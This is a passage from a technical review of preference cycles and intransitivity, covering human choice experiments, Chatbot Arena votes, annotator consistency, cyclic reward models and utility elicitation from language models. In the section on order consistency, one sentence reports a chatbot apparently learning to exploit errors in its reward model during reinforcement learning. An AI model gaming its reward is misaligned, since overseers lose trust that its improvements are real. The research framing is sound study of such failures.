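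Schmidt and Stolpe (2011) explain in *Transitivity in health utility measurement* how such a reversal implies a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the safer gamble over the long shot but values the safer gamble at $4 and the long shot at $5. If she considers each gamble as good as receiving its price for certain, she should prefer the long shot to $4.50, and $4.50 to the safer gamble. Her original choice of the safer gamble over the long shot completes the cycle.

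The argument assumes that choosing and pricing reveal the same preferences. If people give more weight to the prize when naming a price than when choosing, each method could produce a transitive ranking, and the reversal would be due to framing. Researchers can avoid this by offering the sure sum as a third option and asking only for choices. In one such experiment from 1991, 28 people made choices that formed the predicted cycle, and one person made choices that formed the opposite cycle.

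Researchers often treat an imbalance between the two opposite cycles as evidence against noise, because they assume random errors would produce both equally often. But random errors can produce more of one cycle if more people have transitive preferences that a single error would turn into it. In a 1998 experiment with 90 people, ten chose in the predicted cycle and three in the opposite one. Another 59 gave transitive answers that a single error would turn into the predicted cycle, and 18 gave transitive answers that a single error would turn into the opposite one. Both ratios are about 3.3 to 1, so equally frequent errors on every question could account for the whole imbalance.

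Schmidt and Stolpe designed an experiment on health states to remove this bias. They asked 98 students to choose between treatments that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained and the days with migraine each week. They used a pretest to adjust the options so that errors would produce the two cycles about equally often. They also arranged the attributes so that each treatment beat the next on two of the three, and the last beat the first in the same way. Anyone who chose by counting advantages would therefore choose in a cycle.

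The attributes formed a majority cycle by design, but few students chose in a cycle. One student in the first set of three treatments and two in the second chose in the predicted cycle, while five and six chose in the opposite one, a difference that was not significant. The majority preferences did not form a cycle either. In the first set, 61 students preferred C to A, 58 preferred A to B, and 58 preferred C to B. Each student saw each pair only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the few individual cycles were stable.

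A group's combined preferences can also be cyclic when no individual member's are. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, criticise Tversky's analysis for not allowing participants to have different true rankings. This problem matters most when researchers ask each question only once and combine the answers.

A remaining defence of cyclic preferences is that most experiments use the wrong gambles for most people. To address this, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, designed gambles separately for each of 54 students. For each student, they first found money amounts, x0 to x5, that the student regarded as equally spaced, then used these amounts in gambles with three equally likely outcomes.

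| Gamble | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x4 | x4 | x2 |
| B | x2 | x5 | x3 |
| C | x3 | x3 | x4 |

A is two steps better than B in the first outcome and one step worse in each of the others. B has the same kind of advantage over C, and C over A. Regret theory assumes that people give extra weight to large differences because they anticipate regret, so it predicts a cycle. The students' choices contained few cycles, and Baillon and colleagues could not reject random error as the explanation. Prospect theory, which departs from expected utility but keeps transitivity, predicted the choices better.

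Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) give some support to the other side in *Ever Since Allais*, which tests all the axioms of expected utility for each participant. For most people, violations of independence, the axiom economists have most often relaxed, were small compared with violations of ordering or monotonicity. Ordering includes completeness as well as transitivity, and monotonicity requires preferring a gamble that offers better chances of higher prizes. The result therefore suggests that a single utility often fits poorly, but it doesn't show how much of the misfit comes from cycles.

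### The disease problem

Framing experiments can reveal inconsistency with only two options. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

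In the first group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme, compared with 22 per cent in the second. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size.

Random variation around one utility cannot explain this difference, because it would give the certain programme the same choice probability under both wordings. The original experiment had about 150 people in each group, and with groups that size a gap of 50 percentage points is far too large to be chance. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least about half the participants would have answered differently under the other wording.

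As in the earlier example of surgery and radiotherapy, fitting one utility to the pooled answers hides the framing effect. The log odds of choosing the certain programme were about 0.94 when the question described lives saved and −1.27 when it described deaths, but the score difference fitted to the pooled answers is only −0.12.

The experiment cannot show how consistent any one person is, because each participant answered only one version. It also relies on readers taking the two descriptions to mean the same thing. Some might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme better in that version. Showing both versions to the same people would reveal individual changes of mind, but anyone who noticed that the questions matched might repeat their first answer to be consistent.

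## Records of human votes and annotations

Votes on chatbots and labels for training data come from ordinary use, whereas laboratory experimenters often choose options to provoke a cycle. These records therefore give a better idea of how well one score per item fits in practice, but they are harder to interpret because thousands of people contribute and most see a given pair only once.

### The Chatbot Arena test

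Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site fits one Bradley-Terry score per model and publishes the ranking. Xing asked whether any set of scores could explain 57,477 of these comparisons, which covered 64 models. Xing dropped the ties (31 per cent of comparisons), kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and then kept the largest group of models linked by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 of their 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes.

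The cyclic component made up 4.2 per cent of the squared log odds. Chance alone produces some cyclic component, because observed win rates never match the true probabilities exactly. Xing used a bootstrap test to estimate how much. The test uses the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities to simulate as many votes on each pair as the real data contain, then calculates the cyclic share. Over 2,000 simulations the share averaged 2.5 per cent, and it exceeded 3.5 per cent in one simulation in twenty. The p-value for the observed share was 0.008, so Xing rejected the hypothesis that a single score per model had generated the votes.

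The result depends somewhat on which votes are included. With a minimum of 200 votes per pair the p-value was again 0.008, and with a minimum of 50 it was 0.046. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes. Ties pull all the log odds towards zero, which may dilute the signal, but the evidence against a single score is still stronger when ties are excluded. No individual loop stood out, since the largest loop sum among three models was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given the number of loops.

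### A small misfit on average

The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, and much of that is noise. The 74 pairs contain 43 independent loops, so Xing's likelihood-ratio statistic would average about 43 by chance alone, and its actual value was 70.6. The excess over 43 corresponds to a loss of about 0.0013 bits. By the one-eighth law, that is a typical error of about 2 percentage points in the probability of a close contest. The loss would be more than twenty times as large for a three-item cycle in which each item beats the next 60 per cent of the time.

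An average over all pairs can hide larger errors in the pairs that matter most to a developer, such as a new version of a model against the old one. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for such errors in a larger Arena record of 1.8 million votes on 129 models. They multiplied the score difference by a constant that depended on how closely the two models were related, set at 1 for unrelated models. The constant was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3 per cent.

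Tversky and Russo found the same pattern with rectangles, whose sizes people judged more reliably when the shapes were alike. This pattern also violates the loop condition. Suppose A and B are versions of one model, C is unrelated, and their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The log odds are 0.69 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C, so the loop sum is 0.19 instead of zero. But the higher-scoring model still wins most votes in every pair. Multipliers like these could explain some of Xing's cyclic share without any preference cycle.

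These results are harder to reconcile with Xing's own explanation, limited attention, which predicts that voters will be less decisive about models that are hard to tell apart. Ties complicate the comparison, because voters declared a tie in 44 per cent of battles between versions of one model, against 35 per cent for unrelated models. Some voters who saw no difference may have called a tie, so that the decisive votes came from people who did see a difference. When Bakshi and colleagues modelled the ties instead of dropping them, the multiplier for versions of one model fell to 1.21, while those for the other two groups hardly changed.

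Accounting for family relationships between models left the leaderboard almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.9999, because about 89 per cent of the votes were between unrelated models. More flexible statistical models that allow cycles predicted held-out votes almost no better than plain scores did, and they did worse on pairs absent from their training data. One score per model is adequate for a ranking, but direct votes are better for estimating the odds between two related models. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points, whereas votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points however many there were.

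### Pooling over prompts and voters

Both analyses pool votes from many people on many prompts. Pooling can break the loop condition even if every voter follows the Bradley-Terry model on every prompt (see the section on pooling), and Xing acknowledges that this could explain the cyclic share. Bakshi and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this explanation for related models by sorting prompts into 20 topics and giving each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers remained above 1. But topics are coarse, and the Arena data contain only one vote per prompt, so finer differences between prompts could still matter.

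Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge two or three answers to each of 200 prompts and choose one. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two answers should not depend on the third. When the third answer came from a model closely related to one of the models behind the first two, it took votes mainly from that related model, shifting the log odds between the first two answers by 0.10 in the pooled choices. Comparing choices within each prompt reduced the average shift to 0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

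Pooling votes across prompts can also hide cycles. If three models' answers form a cycle on every prompt, but the cycle runs in opposite directions on two halves of the prompts, each model wins half its votes against each of the others and the totals show no cycle. Differences in general ability still show in the totals because they favour the same model on most prompts. Comparisons between whole models may therefore contain far fewer cycles than comparisons between answers to a single prompt, and reward models have to score individual answers.

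### The search for cycles among single answers

Measuring cycles among answers requires people to compare all three pairs from a set of three answers to the same prompt, preferably more than once. Few datasets allow this. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but tests only language-model judges for cycles. Most of the human comparisons could not have contained a cycle because of how they were labeled. They come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and a comment from these sites counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher score. If A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A is also later and higher-scoring than C, so the labels are transitive even if the readers' preferences were not.

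The cycles in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) have the opposite problem. The paper constructs them from existing ratings by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for example by comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. Such data can test whether a model can learn cycles, but not whether people produce them.

The closest measurements of human judgements come from web search. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), crowd workers compared documents returned for the same query. After the researchers combined the workers' judgements, over 90 per cent of triples without ties were transitive. An earlier study cited there found at least 98 per cent for individual judges. Random choices would give 75 per cent. Of the triples with two or more ties, only 32 per cent were transitive. If A seems equal to B, and B to C,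 the two unnoticed differences may add up to a noticeable one between A and C.

These were judgements about search results, where people may agree on what counts as relevant. For chatbot answers, the rate of cycles in human choices remains largely unmeasured. Failing to find cycles would not prove that there are none. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test, so that the data must provide positive evidence for weak stochastic transitivity. By Toyoda's formula, if the better of each pair among three items wins 60 per cent of the time, reaching the 5 per cent significance level takes about 105 comparisons per pair. At 55 per cent, it takes about 420. The test also requires equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, which neither Arena nor most training datasets provide.

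### Agreement with oneself and with others

Repeating a question is a simpler test of consistency than looking for cycles. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The two judgements matched in 73.9 per cent of cases where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent where they had first called it "slightly better".

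Picking a favourite 80 per cent of the time would produce 68 per cent agreement (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68) if the two judgements are independent and nobody switches to a tie. Even if the same person had a fixed ranking of three options, noise alone would make their answers about the three pairs form a cycle 16 per cent of the time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes counting cyclic triples as an inexpensive substitute for repeated questions. A raw count measures consistency if the annotator applies one fixed criterion, but it cannot distinguish cyclic preferences from carelessness.

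Different people agree less. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. The dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed in 63 per cent of cases. Wu also secretly swapped some of the choices, showing participants the answer they had rejected under a heading that described it as their selection and asking them to justify it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. This suggests that people remember little about many of their choices, but someone can forget which of two unfamiliar texts she chose and still have had a reason for choosing it.

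In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers reflect no preference. One annotator in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A random-utility model would treat this as a utility that varies widely. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that reading when someone weighs real considerations differently each time, but object to it when the person has no opinion or their answers depend on the wording.

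### Ratings, wording, length and position

Researchers can also ask annotators to rate each answer separately and derive choices from the ratings, but these choices often differ from those made by comparing answers directly. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, first one at a time and then in pairs. The two sets of scores disagreed about which answer was better in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. Ties in one set probably account for part of this figure, because two unrelated methods that never produced ties would disagree only about half the time. The paper suggests that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together.

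Pairwise judgements may be more reliable than ratings, though the evidence is mixed. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings by both methods and agreed with one another more in the pairwise task for at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 review that favours pairwise judgements and a 2025 study that found the two methods about equally reliable.

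To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 per cent of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. With only three pairs, the percentage may not apply to other prompts, and some annotators may have seen a real difference in meaning.

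Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, so their inconsistency does not simply average out. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is therefore unclear whether removing these annotators made the verdicts more accurate.

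Answer length affects people's choices in a way no consistency check would detect. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, human annotators comparing answers in Hindi for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6 per cent of the time. Longer answers may be more complete, or people may take length as a sign of effort. Either way, the fitted scores can absorb this preference, just as they absorb a preference for concise answers. Arena's "style control" partly corrects for this by adding length and formatting to the model as separate terms.

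There is less evidence on position effects in human annotators. Wu describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) changed their ratings by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale when they saw a pair of answers again in reverse order. But they were rating how similar the answers were, so neither position had an obvious advantage.

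### What response times and gaze add

In Xing's data on rotated bars, the experimenters set the true difference between the bars, from zero to three steps in either direction, so researchers can check how much of it a label captures. They cannot do this for two chatbot answers, because nobody knows the true difference in quality. When the bars differed by one step, the least sensitive of the 25 participants had a 61 per cent chance of choosing correctly and the most sensitive had a 94 per cent chance. A Bradley-Terry fit to either person's choices would rank the bars correctly, but the gaps between the scores would be six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive.

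Large differences favoured the left bar as often as the right, so "left" was about equally likely at every size of difference. A single choice therefore gave almost no information about the size of the difference, while response times gave a little.

People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. At a given difference in angle, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one full step of difference in angle. In Xing's model this resembles a default tendency, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it. The behavior of text annotators fits this second explanation. De Langis and colleagues hid the text of answer pairs until readers moved the mouse over it, and recorded where 300 people looked. Readers went back to the answer they eventually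 chose in 38.4 per cent of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4 per cent. Of those who reread anything, 74.0 per cent returned to their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made.

Response times have been less useful for training reward models. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give larger score differences to comparisons that an annotator made faster than their other comparisons of texts of similar length. They used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each of 10,461 answer pairs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was 72.4 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent when they randomized the order of the response times. Agreement among the four annotators was a better guide to preference strength, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

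Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were a poor measure of preference strength because they included extra tasks, such as writing a justification. The mouse-tracking study supports this explanation, since it measured reading directly and found that annotators agreed less when they spent longer reading. Platforms could record the time to the first choice separately, but several labels per pair already give developers some information about preference strength that a single label lacks.

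## Training experiments: reward models that allow cycles

A standard reward model gives each response one score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. Several research teams have built models that allow cycles, but if every response loses to some other response, developers have no best response to train a chatbot towards.

### Networks that compare two responses directly

The simplest alternative is a network that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the log odds that the first response is better. It handles each pair separately, so its answers don't have to fit a ranking.

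This freedom requires much more computation. Scoring 100 responses with a standard reward model takes 100 runs of the network, but comparing every pair takes 4,950. The result can also depend on which response comes first, because language models process text in order. Suppose the network gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning when A comes first and 45 per cent when A comes second. Whichever response comes first then gets the higher probability. Developers shuffle the order during training, but according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* the output is "still highly asymmetric". Averaging the log odds over both orders removes this effect, and gives A a 58 per cent chance here, but doubles the number of runs.

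### Vectors instead of scores

The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced, avoids both problems by giving each response a vector. In the smallest version, the vector has two coordinates, a and b, and the log odds are

L(i over j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of presentation cannot matter. The network computes each vector from the prompt and a single response, so 100 responses take 100 runs, followed by a small amount of arithmetic for the pairs.

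Three small vectors are enough for a cycle. Let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 1) and C be (−1, −1). Then

L(A over B) = 1 · 1 − 0 · 0 = 1

L(B over C) = 0 · (−1) − 1 · (−1) = 1

L(C over A) = (−1) · 0 − (−1) · 1 = 1

Each response beats the next 73 per cent of the time. When the responses are plotted as vectors, response i beats response j if the shorter turn from vector i to vector j is anticlockwise. The three responses form a cycle because their vectors are spread all the way round the origin.

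Bradley-Terry is the special case where each response's vector has its score as the first coordinate and 1 as the second. The formula then reduces to r_i − r_j. These vectors all end on a line above the origin, so they cannot surround it.

Larger versions use several pairs of coordinates and add up the products, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough pairs, the model can reproduce any table of log odds. The developers tested versions with one to four pairs.

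### A score plus a cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the General Preference Model can struggle to represent a cycle and a clear favourite together. If a fourth response, D, is better than A, B and C, no two-coordinate vector for D can represent this. The vectors for A, B and C add up to (0, 0), so D's log odds against them always sum to zero and cannot all be positive.

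A second pair of coordinates solves the problem. D gets (0, 0) in the first pair and (1, 1) in the second, and the other three keep their first pair and get (0, 1) in the second. D now beats each of them with log odds of 1, and the cycle is unchanged. But the second pair is just a Bradley-Terry score of 1 for D and 0 for the rest. Huang and colleagues therefore build such a score into their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model:

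L(i over j) = (r_i − r_j) + (a skew-symmetric product of the two vectors)

The network limits the size of the product, so a response with a high enough score beats every member of a cycle, however complicated the cycle is.

They also argue that the General Preference Model has this weakness at any fixed size. Their proof is not very convincing because it copies one cycle into every pair of coordinates, when the cycle would fit into one pair and leave the others free for D. A harder case is a set of five responses in which each beats the next two by the same log odds. These preferences need all four coordinates of a two-pair model, and D's log odds again sum to zero. A third pair would leave coordinates free for D, so the objection is about how efficiently the model uses its coordinates.

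The hybrid also doesn't cleanly separate ranking from cycles. The product is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues accept that the vectors may have captured part of the ranking, so the model's two parts may not match the score and cyclic components of the Hodge decomposition.

### What to optimise when no response is best

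If preferences are cyclic, a chatbot that always gives the same response will lose to some rival that gives a different one. Game theory's solution is to choose responses at random according to a von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over responses that no rival, whether a single response or another distribution, beats more than half the time.

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. The von Neumann winner gives each response a third of the time. A rival that always gives A wins 50 per cent of the time against A, 90 per cent against B and 10 per cent against C, which averages 50 per cent. If the chatbot instead gave A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, a rival that always gave C would win 60 per cent of the time.

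A von Neumann winner exists for any set of preferences, because the contest is a symmetric game in which either side could copy the other's strategy. If one response beats all the others, always giving that response is a von Neumann winner.

The mix can look very different from the Bradley-Terry ranking. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent, and C beats A 60 per cent. In a balanced design the fit ranks A first, since A's average win rate is 65 per cent, compared with 45 for C and 40 for B. But the von Neumann winner gives C most often:

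| Response | Margin above 50% in the contest between the other two | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points (B over C) | 2/7, or 29% |
| B | 10 points (C over A) | 1/7, or 14% |
| C | 40 points (A over B) | 4/7, or 57% |

A chatbot that always gave A would lose to C 60 per cent of the time. A is still the right choice for a developer who wants the highest average win rate against these three responses, but the mix is better against a rival that can adapt.

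In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains language models towards such a mix. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Later methods approach the equilibrium through self-play. In each round, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then makes the more successful responses more likely.

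When preferences form a cycle, self-play can keep switching between responses. If a chatbot gives A too often, C becomes successful, and once C is common, B becomes successful. The convergence proofs in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and by Huang and colleagues therefore apply to the average of the models from all the rounds. In the experiments, both teams ran three rounds and tested the individual models, not their average.

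The target also depends on what the method averages. General Preference Optimization, the training method in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, averages log odds instead of win rates. In the uneven example, that would raise C's share of the mix from 57 to 64 per cent.

### Accuracy on constructed cycles and on benchmarks

The General Preference Model's developers first tested it on the cycles they had constructed by switching criteria between comparisons, in four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. After 50 passes through the data, the model predicted every test comparison correctly. A Bradley-Terry model scored 50 per cent on one dataset and about 62 per cent on the other three. No ranking can agree with more than two of the three choices in a cycle, so 62 per cent is close to the maximum of 67. Because the test comparisons came from the same datasets as the training comparisons, the result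 shows that the model can store cycles but is only weak evidence that it can predict them for new prompts.

Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beat all three members of each cycle. Accuracy rose in two stages, first from 50 to 75 per cent and then towards 100. A model that has learned only that the fourth response wins gets three of the six pairs right and is at chance on the other three, which gives 75 per cent. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a General Preference Model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. A General Preference Model with two coordinates never learned the cycles.

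RewardBench tests reward models on ordinary data. The model picks the better of two responses to a prompt, or the best of four in RewardBench 2. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for models trained on about 80,000 comparisons. The vectors have two coordinates.

| Model | RewardBench, in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | RewardBench, rerun by Huang and colleagues | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
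| Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | 74.9 | 79.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemma 2B, General Preference Model | 80.3 | 81.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 2B, hybrid | – | 82.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama 8B, Bradley-Terry | 90.6 | 90.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 8B, General Preference Model | 91.4 | 91.1 | 70.1 |
| Llama 8B, hybrid | – | 91.8 | 71.0 |

With Gemma, the General Preference Model's lead over Bradley-Terry shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2 in the rerun. The General Preference Model's score hardly changed, but Bradley-Terry's rose by five points, so most of the original lead came from a weak Bradley-Terry baseline. On RewardBench 2, the lead disappeared.

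With Llama, the hybrid's lead of about one point over Bradley-Terry is also fragile. Removing small components, such as the rule that every vector has length 1, changed the hybrid's score by up to a point and sometimes improved it. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's performance on prompts with several equally good answers, but with Llama their percentages for these prompts correspond to 76 correct out of 102 for the hybrid and 75 for Bradley-Terry.

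### Training chatbots on these preferences

A better test is whether the reward models produce better chatbots. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge a chatbot's answers against those of a reference model. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-corrected win rate.

Correcting for answer length reverses the result in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. In one comparison after three rounds of training, the chatbot trained on the General Preference Model won 48.3 per cent of the time, against 44.2 per cent for the one trained on Bradley-Terry scores. But the first chatbot's answers were 20 per cent longer, and its length-corrected win rate was 37.7 per cent, against 42.2 per cent for the second. The chatbot trained on Bradley-Terry scores had the higher corrected win rate in all four combinations of training method and preference-model size. The paper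 suggests that the longer answers may cover more aspects of a prompt, but the judge's bias towards length would produce the same pattern.

Huang and colleagues had more success. With preference models built on Gemma, the corrected win rate after three rounds was 40.1 per cent for Bradley-Terry, 40.3 for the General Preference Model and 43.0 for the hybrid, rising to 44.8 when they changed the hybrid's weights from round to round. With preference models built on Llama, the win rates were 40.6, 41.1, 40.6 and 41.9, in the same order.

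The best results came from relying less on the cyclic part. In round t, the method multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and only 29 and 42 per cent of its normal weight in the next two. When the team reversed the schedule with the Llama-based model, so that training started with the cyclic part alone, the win rate fell from 41.9 to 38.7 per cent.

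*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. The method samples eight responses to each prompt and computes each response's average product against the other seven, separately for each pair of coordinates. It rescales these averages so that every pair has the same spread, then adds them. A monitor reduces the weight of any pair that starts to dominate. With three pairs of coordinates, the chatbot's length-corrected win rate was 56.5 per cent, compared with 41.9 for similar training on Bradley-Terry scores. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens (word pieces) against 1,893.

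### Cycles or capacity?

Representing cycles cannot directly improve accuracy on RewardBench. Every question has a designated better response, so a model that gives each response a single score could get them all right. Models that allow cycles could still benefit indirectly, if the training data contain cycles that would otherwise distort the scores. But they also have more parameters and a different training objective, and either could explain a gain of a point or two.

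The chatbot results are similarly ambiguous. Umer and colleagues varied the number of coordinate pairs and found corrected win rates of 44.2 per cent with one pair, 51.9 with two, 56.5 with three and 55.7 with six. They treat the one-pair version as equivalent to a single score, but one pair can already represent a three-way cycle, as the vectors for A, B and C showed. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding capacity to a model that could already represent cycles.

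Some of the improvement also came from the rest of the method. The monitor has nothing to rebalance when there is only one pair of coordinates. With three pairs, switching the monitor off lowered the win rate by 3.7 points, and rescaling all the pairs together instead of separately lowered it by 4.2 points.

The averaging step also limits what a cycle can contribute. In a group containing one each of A, B and C, every response has log odds of 1 against one rival and −1 against the other, so all the averages are zero and the group provides no training signal. If the group contains a second copy of A, C's average rises to one-third and B's falls to minus one-third, which pushes the chatbot towards C. That is the right direction for reaching an even mix, but it matters only if people's preferences between such responses are cyclic.

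A direct test would be to remove the cyclic component from a trained model's log odds and check whether the model then predicts human choices less accurately. Few datasets contain the human comparisons this test would need.

### When only the order matters

A Bradley-Terry model can predict the wrong choice probabilities and still be useful. In best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models, a chatbot writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Doubling all the scores or changing the gaps between them doesn't affect which response is returned, as long as the order stays the same.

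Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend the Bradley-Terry model by arguing that a reward model needs only "order consistency", which means ranking responses in the same order as their true values. Bradley-Terry training is one way to achieve this. Another is to train an ordinary classifier on each response separately to predict whether it won its comparison. The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a random opponent, so on balanced data it should produce the Borda order, as a Bradley-Terry fit does.

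Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model which agrees with enough of the annotators' choices must also get most of the true order right, provided annotators make fewer mistakes when the options differ more in value. By their formula, a reward model would have to match more than 99.9 per cent of the annotations to guarantee that it orders 90 per cent of pairs correctly. Human annotators agree with one another far less often. A reward model may still do much better than the proof guarantees.

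They then compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs. These covered six language models, two Anthropic datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotation noise, three kinds of reward model, four levels of annotation availability and five random seeds. They judged each reward model by the responses it selected in best-of-N sampling, and concluded that classifiers were an effective and more flexible alternative to Bradley-Terry.

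The study also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that such responses usually differ more in value, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. These comparisons would also help set the relative level of scores on different prompts, which same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined.

However, the annotators in these experiments were existing reward models with noise added. Each response had a fixed score behind the noisy labels, so the true preferences contained no cycles. The theory also assumes that the true preferences have no cycles. If preferences are cyclic, there is no true order for a reward model to preserve.

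Some uses also require more than the right order. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, so the size of the score gaps matters. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either of two responses, their scores differ by 1, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Ideal training would make it give the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 3, it would do so 95 per cent of the time, although the order is the same.

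Later results partly support the defence. On RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best response, Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model scored the same with Llama. Bradley-Terry did worse in longer reinforcement learning. In experiments by Umer and colleagues, the chatbot trained on Bradley-Terry scores peaked before the end of the third pass through the prompts and then declined, probably because it had learned to exploit errors in the reward. But their own chatbot, trained with a reward model that allows cycles, also declined when they switched off the monitor, and by the fifth pass it was 8.7 points behind the monitored version.

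## Experiments on language models: eliciting utilities from forced choices

Researchers can fit utilities to a language model's own choices by asking it many times which of two outcomes it prefers. Repeating a question is easier with a language model than with people, because the model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. Psychologists have to disguise repeated questions because people remember their first answer.

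### From 500 outcomes to 500 utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known experiment of this kind, Mazeika and colleagues asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. The outcomes include the model receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, seeing global poverty fall by 10 per cent, and learning that an asteroid has devastated the Earth.

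Each question presented two outcomes as options A and B and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer with one letter. The experimenters asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, at a temperature of 1, which means the model sampled answers according to the probabilities it gave them. They averaged the answers over both orders to get a choice probability, so a model that always answered A counted as indifferent.

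Asking about every pair would have taken too many queries, so the experimenters chose pairs in rounds. They began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. In each later round, they looked for unused pairs whose fitted means were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They asked the language model about a random batch of these pairs and fitted the utilities again.

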